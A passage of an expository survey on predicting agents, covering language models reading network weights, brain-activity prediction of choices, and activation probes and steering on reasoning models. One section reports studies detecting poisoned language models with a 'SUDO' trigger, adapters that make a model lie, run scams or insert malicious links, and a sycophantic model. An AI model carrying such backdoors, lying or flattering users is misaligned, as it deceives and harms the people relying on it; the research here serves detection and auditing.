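A model could get these answers by inspection or by simulating the network in its head. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, h, which starts at 0. After each opponent move, the new value is relu(h + d), where d is 1 if the opponent just defected and 0 otherwise. The network cooperates if h is below 0.5. A reader can simulate it against an opponent who cooperates, defects and then cooperates again:

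1. In round 1, h is 0, so the network cooperates.
2. The opponent cooperated, so h is still 0 and the network cooperates.
3. The opponent defected, so h becomes 1 and the network defects.
4. The opponent cooperated, but h is relu(1 + 0) = 1, so the network still defects.

A reader could instead notice that nothing in the formula can lower h, so one defection makes the network defect forever. This reasoning is inspection in the fuller sense, because it covers every possible history without running through any of them.

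Crayton describes the model's success as "simulation of a network from its parameters", and some of the evidence supports this. The model was right in all six of its replies about networks with shuffled weights, and a shuffled network has no familiar strategy to recognise. Rescaling and reordering the hidden units, which hides how the network was built, also made no measurable difference.

But the model probably didn't write out the whole calculation. A single round takes more than 1,000 multiplications for a network trained in the ordinary way, while Crayton reports that completed replies involved several thousand tokens of reasoning. The model still recovered the strategy in all 18 replies about trained networks. It may have found shortcuts like the one about h, or done much of the arithmetic without writing it down. *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) gives an example of a different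 model, Astra, calculating without writing out the steps. Eam and Skye gave Astra an image's raw colour values as a text file, without the image's dimensions, and Astra correctly guessed that the image was a jack of spades.

Inspection has little advantage over black-box testing on networks this small. Crayton tried a simple search that was given only the number of states in the strategy and could query the network's move on chosen histories. With 16 queries it recovered five of eight strategies, and with 256 all eight. Crayton adds that better query methods have existed for years. Running the network on all 2,047 histories of up to ten moves would also take far less computation than one reply from a language model. Reading the weights is useful mainly to someone who has them but can't run the network.

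The repair results are much worse, even though the planted fault involved only two of the 1,218 weights. A model can apparently follow a network's calculation quite well without being able to tell which weights are wrong. The model's typical repair changed just one weight. Crayton found that this was partly because the prompt said that someone had changed the network "in one output". With a clearer prompt, the typical repair changed two weights, but only two of 18 repairs worked. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, fixing and writing weights, similarly concludes that models lack the precision to patch faults.

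### Guesses from familiar templates

A language model can rely more on guessing when the network it reads is larger. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, but no tools or class names.

Claude recognised classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a very common dataset of small photographs. It noticed that the output weights separated classes 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are the vehicles in the dataset's usual order, from the rest, which are the animals. Ahmed then rearranged one network's outputs to put the vehicles at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the new grouping correctly but still assigned the classes in their usual order, so it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

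Claude did worse on less familiar data. It mistook a satellite image classifier, which was 99.57% accurate, for a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly found a feature that responds to green and favours output 4, but it labelled that output "frog" when the output stands for trees.

Claude's arithmetic was often impressive, though. Ahmed had stopped one network after three training updates, and Claude estimated about three from the running averages stored in its weights. Each average starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each update. If the new values are close to 0, the average after three updates is about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, and the stored averages were near that number.

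Ahmed concludes that Claude combines local arithmetic with memories of well-known datasets, rather than following signals through the network. Most of the tests were run only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for anyone. Ahmed proposes a fairer test, in which the model gets one specific input and must give the network's exact output. Crayton's test with 15 histories is close to this, though with much smaller networks, and the model passed it. The two studies used different models, but both results are consistent with a model calculating what it can and relying on familiar templates when the network is too large.

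Kundu found the same habit in a larger set of tests. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 had to identify which of four simple control tasks a network had learned. Kundu had padded all the networks to eight inputs and four outputs so that the shape wouldn't reveal the task. A standard benchmark called LunarLander happens to have the same shape, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When Kundu used a different shape, Claude was right in all seven replies that mentioned padding or unused inputs, and wrong in all 21 that didn't.

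Kundu also removed the labelled grid that Goedecke and Maier object to. The new networks played Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no layout to draw. Claude still named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It found the bytes with the largest weights and, for Pong and Breakout, matched them to published memory maps that it remembered. It had no map that fitted Ms. Pac-Man, and got that game wrong all five times.

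Templates help a predictor when the agent is a familiar kind. Someone could mislead a predictor that relies on them by giving a network the shape of a well-known one, much as a programmer could name a defecting strategy "AlwaysCooperate".

### Networks written as programs

The networks that Astra wrote are much easier to read than trained ones. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and another copy of Astra to translate one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python. Both knew the rules of the game and could analyse the weights with code, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Claude Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and the copy of Astra took about four.

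Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In the first layer, two hidden units detect the ball's direction and four others compute its landing column. The second layer steers the paddle there. Both models also found that the network ignores the bricks. When the team repeated the test without giving the models any information about the game, their programs still reproduced the network's outputs.

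This is prediction by inspection at its most successful, because it produced a complete and readable account of the policy. It worked because the network was a program to begin with. Astra had first designed a strategy and then translated it into weights, and it used very few of them:

| | Astra's network | A trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that aren't zero | 815 of 20,486 (4%) | Nearly all |
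| Typical size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

The large weights turn hidden units into switches. Suppose a unit multiplies the distance between the paddle and the ball's landing column by 500. Even a distance of one column gives 500, which outweighs everything else, so a reader can read the unit as "if the ball will land to the right, move right". In a trained network, by contrast, a move may depend on dozens of small contributions, none of them decisive. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in 21 transformers that a language model had written for language tasks, where 99% of the weights were exactly zero and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

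A network can be readable even if it plays badly. The two models also translated weaker networks written by other language models, including one that scored only 1 point, and reproduced the networks' mistakes in every state tested. The team tried this only on networks written by language models. Crayton's results show that a model can also recover a trained network's strategy, at least when the network is tiny and the strategy has only a few states.

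A developer who wants others to predict an agent could therefore write its network in this style. But the method works best for tasks that a short program can already do, and for those the program is the better choice, since every model that Goworek and colleagues tested scored higher with a Python program than with a network. They also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program. Its network labelled only 50% of the images correctly, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same size.

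### Poisoned models and malicious adapters

The most practical use of weight reading would be to check whether a language model is dangerous without running it. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some to write gibberish whenever the keyword "SUDO", in angle brackets, appeared. Astra received a clean and a poisoned model as text files and had to identify the poisoned one. It could read and write files but couldn't run any code.

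In a harder version, the team used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Two adapters were harmless, one making the model talk as if to a child and the other making it gloomy. Two were malicious, one making the model lie and the other making it run a scam. A final test used adapters with a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct |
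|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| A malicious adapter | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

Guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence. Guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but the 32 cases all came from the same four adapters, so they aren't independent. The ten successes aren't independent either, because they came from repeated runs on the same comparison. Each time, Astra cited the same few rare tokens, which had trained weights in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one.

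Astra identified these tokens as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, because the team had drawn it from the whole vocabulary, including tokens that rarely appear in ordinary text. An attack that made the model write ordinary sentences might not leave this trace. Astra never found the real trigger or described the malicious behaviour in any run. For the model poisoned at the end of training, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model would stop writing too early.

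Black-box testing would have been easier in some of these cases. For example, a few simple questions would probably expose an adapter that always lies. Weight reading would be most valuable for a backdoor, because testers are unlikely to type the trigger by chance, but Astra did no better than guessing in that case.

Kundu had more success with Python. Claude Opus 5.5 compared pairs of language models with 270 million weights, one trained to answer correctly and the other to agree with the user's suggestion. It identified the sycophantic model in all six attempts without running either model, whereas Astra had failed all four attempts at a similar task. Claude calculated how strongly each model's attention heads copy answer labels such as "A" or "B", on the theory that a sycophantic model repeats the user's choice. However, there were only three pairs, and guessing would get all three right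 one time in eight. Kundu had also given Claude the models' vocabulary and told it what behaviour to look for, which an auditor searching for an unknown objective would not know.

### The distance to a large language model

Kundu measured how much text a network's weights take up. In the most compact format that kept three decimal places, each weight took about 2.6 Claude tokens. At that rate, a prompt of a million tokens can hold a network of about 380,000 weights.

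| Network | Weights | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crayton's repeated-game players | 1,218 | 3,200 |
| The MIT game players | 17,253 | 45,000 |
| The MIT car driver | 171,664 | 450,000 |
| The Turing Institute's poisoned models | 190 million | 500 million |
| The largest open-weight language models | About a trillion | 2.6 trillion |

An agent that reads files can go through a network's weights in pieces, but it can cover only a small fraction of them. In the poisoning test, the small Qwen model that Willison used was limited to 300 turns, or about 10 million tokens of input. That is enough to read only about 1% of the weights in the two models it was comparing, so it couldn't have calculated what either model would write. It still identified the model poisoned throughout training in 23 of 28 attempts, because the evidence was concentrated in a few rows.

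Language models stop reading weights reliably well before the weights become too many to fit into a prompt. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and Yang that Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. A language model with a trillion weights is about 300 million times as large as the 3,457-weight networks.

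## Predicting human choices from brain activity

In Gardner's 1974 column, Nozick imagined a predictor who measures the state of people's brains before they choose. Neuroscientists have since tried something similar, usually by recording people's brain activity while they press a button whenever they like. Their predictions are more accurate than guessing, and most accurate when predicting whether a movement is about to happen. Predicting which option a person will choose, as Newcomb's problem requires, has proved much harder.

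### The readiness potential

In the best-known experiment in this field, *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked five students to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The students watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. The experiment did not predict any of these movements.

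A slow change in voltage called the readiness potential, which Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered in 1965, preceded the movements. When all the movements felt spontaneous, it typically began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The students reported feeling the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, or about 350 milliseconds after the readiness potential began. When they had planned some of the movements ahead, the readiness potential began about a second before the movement.

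Libet and colleagues could measure the brain signal that preceded a movement only by averaging recordings of 40 movements at a time, aligned by when each movement happened. They therefore had to know when the students moved before they could find the signal. The students also had only one movement to make. The experiment suggests how far ahead a prediction might be made, but it doesn't measure how accurate that prediction would be.

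### Left or right

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008), twelve people lay in a scanner and pressed a left or right button when they felt the urge, on average 21.6 seconds into each trial. A screen showed a new letter every half-second, and the participants later picked the letter they had seen when they decided. Nearly 90% of the reported decisions came within a second of the press.

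The researchers scanned each person's brain with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. They trained a separate decoder for each person.

1. The person completes ten runs of five minutes each.
2. The researchers pick a time before the press and a small ball of voxels somewhere in the brain.
3. For each run, they estimate the average pattern in the ball before left presses and the average pattern before right presses.
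4. They fit a classifier to the patterns from nine runs and test it on the two patterns from the tenth.
5. They repeat this until each run has been the test once, and then move on to other times and places.

Suppose a ball has only two voxels, with average readings of 5 and 3 before left presses and 4 and 4 before right presses. The difference between the readings is 2 before left presses and 0 before right presses, so the classifier can predict "left" whenever the difference is above 1. A new pattern of 4.8 and 3.5 has a difference of 1.3, so the classifier predicts "left".

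Two areas, one at the front of the brain and one towards the back, contained information about the choice before people reported making it. At the front, the scanner picked this up 7 seconds ahead. Blood oxygen responds slowly to brain activity, so the activity itself may have come up to 10 seconds ahead, but no prediction can be made until the scanner detects the change. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives the accuracy as 55–60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

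*Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* (Lages, Boyle and Jaworska, 2013) reports that Soon's group later predicted with 60% accuracy, up to 4 seconds ahead, whether people would choose to add or subtract two numbers. It describes this accuracy as similar to that for button presses in the 2008 experiment and in a follow-up that used a stronger scanner (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*).

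The 2008 figure is the decoder's accuracy on patterns that each combined five or six presses of the same button, out of about 11 presses in a five-minute run. Combining presses reduces noise, so accuracy on single presses would probably be lower. The researchers also knew when each press had happened and which presses to group together, and someone filling Newcomb's boxes would not have that information.

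The 50% base rate also depends on who took part. The researchers screened 36 people and kept only those who used both buttons fairly evenly without being told to. Someone who pressed one button 65% of the time could still qualify, and always predicting that button would be right more often than the predictions from the scanner. As before, a prediction that never varies would be useless in Newcomb's problem.

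### Recordings from single neurons

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded 1,019 neurons in 12 epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The patients did Libet's task, pressing a key with the right index finger.

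The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish a short stretch of brain activity near the reported decision from one at least 1.5 seconds earlier. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Neurons | Time before the reported decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 37, recorded together in one session | 500 ms | 73% |
| 256 from the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements | 980 ms | 70% |
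| The same number from that area | 500 ms | Over 80% |
| 512 from the frontal lobe | 1,000 ms | Over 70% |
| 512 from the frontal lobe | 500 ms | Nearly 90% |

The paper's summary gives the lead time for 80% accuracy as 700 milliseconds. The groups of 256 and 512 combine neurons from different patients as if they had all been in one brain, so nobody has achieved those accuracies with one person's neurons. The result for the 37 neurons recorded together is a better indication of how accurate a predictor could be with one patient.

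All these figures are for detecting that a decision to press is near. Three other patients could choose which hand to use, and Fried and colleagues report that they predicted the hand "well above chance levels", though with only 83 neurons.

Accuracy rose as the decision approached partly because more neurons became involved. Of 760 neurons in the frontal lobe, 55 had changed their firing rate a second before the decision, and 128 had done so in the last 400 milliseconds.

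Chance also has less time to change the outcome. Suppose a counter in the brain starts at 0 and repeatedly moves one step left or right at random. When it gets three steps to one side of 0, the person presses the button on that side. An observer who sees the counter at 0 can only guess which button the person will press. When the counter is one step to the right, the person will press the right button 67% of the time, and when it is two steps to the right, 83%. Nobody could predict better from the counter alone, because the remaining steps are random. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* similarly argues that random fluctuations in a decision network can partly predict what it will decide.

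### Drifting noise and a threshold

The readiness potential may itself be mostly noise. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, propose that activity in the motor system drifts up and down all the time, and that a movement begins when the drift happens to cross a threshold. At each moment in their model, the activity

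- rises by a small constant amount, because the person knows that they should move fairly soon,
- loses a fixed fraction of its current value, and
- changes by a random amount.

If researchers average only the last few seconds before each crossing, the result always rises towards the threshold. The same thing happens if someone repeatedly plays a game of tossing a coin until it lands heads three times in a row. The last three tosses of every game are heads, so the proportion of heads across many games rises sharply just before the end. But an observer who sees two heads in a row and predicts that the next toss will end the game is wrong half the time.

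The researchers set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving, and with the same parameters the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They then interrupted people at random with a click that meant "press now". The fastest responses tended to follow activity that was already closer to the threshold before the click. This supports the model, because the participants couldn't have been preparing for a click they didn't expect. However, Schurger and colleagues say it doesn't prove that the readiness potential is spontaneous noise.

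There is also some evidence of preparation. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people could choose to skip ahead while waiting for a target to appear. The brain's electrical signal varied less from trial to trial as a self-initiated skip approached, which suggests that a consistent process comes before such acts.

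If the model is right, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the key press. Activity a second earlier makes a movement more likely, but similar activity often fades without one. Schurger and colleagues expect the resulting false alarms to limit any device that continuously monitors the brain for a coming movement. Fried's experiment doesn't measure well how often false alarms would occur, because every recording in it ended in a key press.

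The model is mainly about when people move, but it could extend to what they choose. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone who is hungry and thirsty. Random fluctuations might determine whether that person chooses a muffin or a cup of coffee. A scanner that picked up those fluctuations early could predict the choice slightly better than chance, even though the person hadn't yet decided.

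### Guessing from earlier choices

People are poor at choosing randomly. If someone switches buttons 60% of the time, always guessing the button they didn't press last time will be right 60% of the time, without any brain data. Lages and colleagues suspect that the decoders in these experiments may have picked up information about the sequence of choices.

Soon and colleagues had offered several arguments against this in 2008. One was that the number of presses before a switch followed an exponential distribution, as it would if people chose at random each time. But that distribution shows only that the chance of switching stayed constant. Someone who switches 60% of the time also produces it, with 60% of their sequences lasting one press, 24% two and about 10% three.

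Their other arguments are better. The information appeared about 12 seconds after the previous trial had ended, when that trial's effect on blood oxygen should have faded, and it grew stronger over time rather than weaker. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014) defend this view in a later reply, *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*.

This dispute matters for Newcomb's problem even though a predictor can use any method that works. If you know the predictor always forecasts the opposite of your last choice, and you took both boxes last time, then you know the million is there. Your new choice gives you no further evidence about the forecast, so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The evidential argument for taking one box applies only if the predictor uses something you don't already know.

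### Cancelling a predicted movement

The researchers behind the button experiment said in a 2008 press release, carried by the news service idw, that they didn't yet know whether people could reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this for simple movements in 2016, using a computer that looked for the readiness potential in real time. The computer showed a stop signal when a movement seemed likely (Uithol and Schurger, 2016, *Reckoning the Moment of Reckoning in Spontaneous Voluntary Movement*).

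According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, people could still cancel a movement if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started, but not if it came later. *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate of 130 milliseconds for this point of no return, and Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, found an average of 250 milliseconds in 12 people. This point probably also varies from one movement to the next.

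A forecast based on the readiness potential therefore predicts what the person will do if nothing interrupts them. That may be good enough for Newcomb's problem, because the person doesn't see the forecast and gets no stop signal. They might still change their mind on their own, and the 2016 experiment doesn't show how often that happens, since its participants were responding to a signal.

### Button presses and deliberate choices

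Nothing was at stake in which button people pressed in these experiments, whereas a person facing Newcomb's boxes could win a million dollars and usually has an argument in mind for their choice. John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers behind the 2008 experiment, acknowledged in an interview quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The “free will” experiment* (2010) that choosing a house or a job isn't the kind of decision researchers can easily study in a scanner.

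*Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites a finding by Uri Maoz and colleagues that the readiness potential is absent before deliberate decisions. If that is right, it could not be used to predict them, but a scanner might find other signals that could.

There is some evidence that arbitrary and reasoned choices have a common basis in the brain. In *Voluntary action as problem-solving*, 26 people solved puzzles in a scanner, either working out the moves themselves or following instructions. Working out the moves activated areas that overlap with those involved in simple voluntary acts. This makes the button experiments more relevant to reasoned choices, but it doesn't show that a decoder trained on arbitrary presses could predict one.

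Reasoned choices might be easier to predict without brain scans. *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?* (2009) quotes Nozick's remark that people "seem to divide almost evenly" on Newcomb's problem, so someone who knew nothing about a player could do little better than guess. Asking the player a week earlier which answer they favoured would probably give a better forecast than today's scanners, but none of these experiments compares the two methods.

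### Brain scanners in Newcomb's problem

In a laboratory version of Newcomb's problem, a participant in a scanner could see a warning that they will soon have to choose. The computer would read the scan, forecast the choice and fill the boxes, and the participant would then have to choose immediately. Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem* suggests a brain scan as the predictor's method and cites the experiments on left and right presses.

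Suppose that the scanner is right 60% of the time whichever choice the participant makes. If we treat the choice as evidence about the forecast, the expected payoffs are:

- One box: 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000
- Both boxes: 0.6 × $1,000 + 0.4 × $1,001,000 = $401,000

One-boxing is worth $199,000 more, since 60% is well above the break-even accuracy of 50.05%.

But the 60% figure comes from a different task. The decoder in the 2008 experiment learned from about a hundred presses by the same person, so a scanner for Newcomb's problem would presumably need to learn from many of the participant's earlier choices between one box and two. If those choices were for real money, the participant would also learn how often the box contained the million.

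Philosophers have mostly assumed a much more accurate scanner. In Adam Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University*, which cites Libet, scanners built into electrical outlets predict whether people passing by will stick a finger in. If the scanner predicts that someone won't, sticking a finger in plays a wonderful melody. If it predicts that they will, walking past brings a stronger shock than sticking a finger in. Sticking a finger in is therefore the better choice whatever the scanner has predicted. A character called Causey accepts this reasoning and calls Neutra, who walks past, irrational. But Causey also admits that the scanners are so accurate that nobody has ever heard the melody or received the stronger shock, which means that only people who follow Causey's advice get shocked.

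A causal decision theorist would still take both boxes, and would compare the brain activity the scanner reads to the inherited gene in Nozick's example. Some evidential decision theorists reach the same conclusion about the gene using an argument called the tickle defence. If the gene works by giving people a taste for scholarship, someone who notices that taste already has evidence of carrying the gene, and going to graduate school adds no more. This defence is harder to apply to the scanner, because the activity it reads comes seconds before people report having decided.

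Whether the causal argument for taking both boxes holds depends on what the early activity is. Soon and colleagues suggest that the decision may first be made in the front of the brain. If so, the scanner detects the decision itself, and deciding on one box causes the computer to put the million in. A causal decision theorist would then have a reason to decide on one box, even if the person became aware of the decision only after the computer had filled the boxes. If the early activity is only a drift that makes one choice slightly more likely, the person decides after the boxes are full, and the causal argument is unaffected.

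## Reading a language model's answer before it reasons

Brain scanners give a slow, noisy signal, but a researcher running a language model can record every activation exactly. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the activations already contain the answer before the model starts writing, an inspector can predict it without waiting for the reasoning. The predictor in Newcomb's problem could fill the boxes at that point.

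*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five small open Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights each. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism.

### The difference-of-means probe

Cox and colleagues ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and built a probe that uses the activations at the final colon.

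1. They ran the model on 500 questions, let it reason and answer, and recorded its activations at the colon in one layer.
2. They averaged the activations that came before a "yes" answer to get μ_yes, and those that came before a "no" answer to get μ_no.
3. They subtracted one average from the other: w = μ_yes − μ_no.
4. For a new question with activations x, they calculated the cosine similarity between x and w, which is (x · w) / (|x| |w|). A higher score makes "yes" more likely.

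Suppose a layer had only two activations, which average 3 and 1 before a "yes" answer and 1 and 2 before a "no". Then w is (2, −1). A new question with activations (2, 1) scores 3/5 = 0.6, and one with activations (1, 3) scores about −0.14, so the probe ranks the first question as more likely to get a "yes".

Cox and colleagues tested the probes on another 500 questions per task. They randomised whether "yes" was option A or option B so that the probes couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

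| Task | AUC, lowest to highest of five models | Gemma 2 9B's accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4%, 87.8% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8%, 88.6% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8%, 89.0% |
| Does the statement follow from the facts given? | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4%, 89.6% |

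These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer by its AUC on the test questions, but those in the first two rows are still close to perfect. The probes also predict the models' mistakes. The smallest Qwen model got only about 67% of the anachronism questions right, so assuming it would always answer correctly would have given the wrong prediction about a third of the time, but its probe had an AUC of 0.988.

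The probes did worst on the logic questions. Most of the models needed to reason to do well on these, and a probe can't read an answer the model hasn't worked out yet.

One experiment by Cox and colleagues allows a comparison between probes and black-box testing. They replaced the model's reasoning with three dots and made it answer immediately. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On the logic questions, two of the Qwen models gave the same answer as before in all 50 cases, although their probes had AUCs of only about 0.7. Forcing an early answer therefore seems to predict these models' answers better than the probes do, perhaps because the few extra words allow more computation. However, Cox and colleagues tried this only on questions that the model had originally answered correctly, and they didn't test a classifier that reads only the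 question.

### Steering the answer

A probe can predict an answer without detecting its cause. To test for a causal effect, Cox and colleagues added multiples of w to the activations at every token the model wrote. If w has a causal effect, adding it should push the model towards "yes" and subtracting it should push the model towards "no".

This changed more answers than adding an equally long vector in a random direction at right angles to w. But at high strengths, even the random vectors often changed about half the answers, as if the model had started guessing. The contrast was clearest in the two largest models, where the random vectors changed fewer answers.

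Steering also changed the reasoning. One model correctly answered no when asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. With w added, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered yes. In another case, a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then concluded that "limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind the changed answers. In a sample of 200:

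- 47 used false statements that supported the new answer.
- 40 used true statements that didn't support it.
- 108 used false statements that didn't support it either.
- 5 looked sound, presumably because GPT-5-mini had made a mistake.

More than half of the reasoning was incoherent, so strong steering seems to damage a model's reasoning as well as redirect it. Cox and colleagues also added w while the model was writing its final answer, so part of the effect may come from making the word for one answer more likely at that point.

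An answer that can be read in advance can still change. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a subtly wrong version, 52% to 78% of the answers to the anachronism questions changed. A forecast made before the reasoning can therefore fail if the reasoning doesn't go as usual, much as a forecast from the readiness potential can fail if someone interrupts the movement.

The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. Its probe had an AUC above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even on that task, steering along the probe's direction changed no more answers than steering along random vectors did.

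### When a model commits to an answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment using the model's own output probabilities. At each token of the response, they calculate how likely the model would be to write "yes" or "no" if it gave its verdict at that point:

δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.6 and 0.08, δ is about 2, so "yes" has 88% of their combined probability. The model commits at the first token where its eventual answer leads by at least 2 and then stays ahead until the verdict appears.

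Researchers asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even and made it write several lines before its verdict. The verdict appeared after about 43 tokens on average, and the model had committed to it about 17 tokens earlier, more than halfway through the response.

When asked whether one sum was larger than another, the model gave its answer at around token 37 but had settled on it about 31 tokens earlier, so it had nearly always settled within the first few tokens. It was right only 84% of the time, and it had settled on eight of its ten wrong answers in advance.

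An observer can't use this definition to forecast, because it requires knowing the final answer and that the leading answer never changed. Zhang and colleagues found that simple rules for detecting commitment as it happens can stop too early, although trained detectors worked in their controlled tasks. The lead was shorter in a stricter version of the experiment.

Calculating δ requires output probabilities but no activations. Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to estimate δ from activations. On prompts with the same wording as the training prompts, the estimates correlated with the true values at about 0.95. When they left one wording out of the training and tested on it, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Steering along the probes' directions changed δ a little but rarely changed the answer.

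A model's verdict can be predictable before the model is committed to it. The model always chose the most probable token in these responses, so simulation could have predicted the verdict perfectly before the first token, even when δ was still close to zero.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion weights and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They tried to predict the final answer to multiple-choice questions from each stage of the reasoning in three ways:

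- a probe on the activations so far,
- forcing the model to answer immediately, and
- asking another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the written reasoning had reached an answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were accurate near the start, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave one answer at least 90% probability throughout. In one of these, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

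On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The answer formed during the reasoning, so an inspector who looked only at the beginning would have learned almost nothing about it. The same happened with small models on easier questions. For example, predictions of the answers that a 1.5-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 would give on MMLU-Redux started near chance, and its answer became readable mostly in the second half of its reasoning.

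An early reading can be wrong even when the probe is working properly, because the model may change its answer as it reasons. On a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 first reasoned toward the answer that would be correct in Python 2. It then corrected its reasoning to account for the question being about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed too. Across the MMLU-Redux responses, such reversals and reconsiderations were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe wasn't confident throughout as in those where it was.

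An ordinary linear probe on a single token did no better than chance in this study. The successful probe used attention, learning which tokens to weight most and combining their activations. The single-token method that works well at the colon of a short prompt doesn't work at arbitrary points in a long chain of reasoning.

For the two large models, forced answers worked about as well as the probe and did not require access to activations. The probe is more efficient, however, because it needs no extra text from the model. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and generated 68% fewer tokens.

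### Tool calls and other actions

Probes can also predict an agent's next action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used them to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, such as a function that changes the volume, or reply without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probes had an AUC above 0.9 for all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 for three of them.

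The AUC fell early in the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The decision read at the start matched the one read at the end more than 80% of the time. So the early prediction is good, but the models' decisions appear to change during the reasoning in a substantial minority of cases.

Steering had a larger effect here than on GPT-OSS 20B. At the strongest setting, it changed between 11% and 79% of the decisions made with reasoning, depending on the model, the requests and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of them. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

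Two other studies found similar signals. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes for tool calls reached a correlation of at least 0.4 with the model's actual decision across many layers and tokens. If calling and not calling a tool were equally common and the errors were balanced, a correlation of 0.4 would mean about 70% accuracy. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a probe for whether a tool is needed. It uses activations the model already computes while processing the prompt, so collecting them requires no extra run.

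In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. When the model reasoned first, probes could read its decision only once the reasoning was under way, but in a version trained to decide without reasoning, they could read it at the prompt. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe can look better than it is if the text already reveals the decision.

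Forcing the original model to answer immediately would have been a poor way to predict what it does after reasoning, because turning off the reasoning changed its behavior. Without reasoning, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% when it reasoned.

### Predicting success and changes of answer

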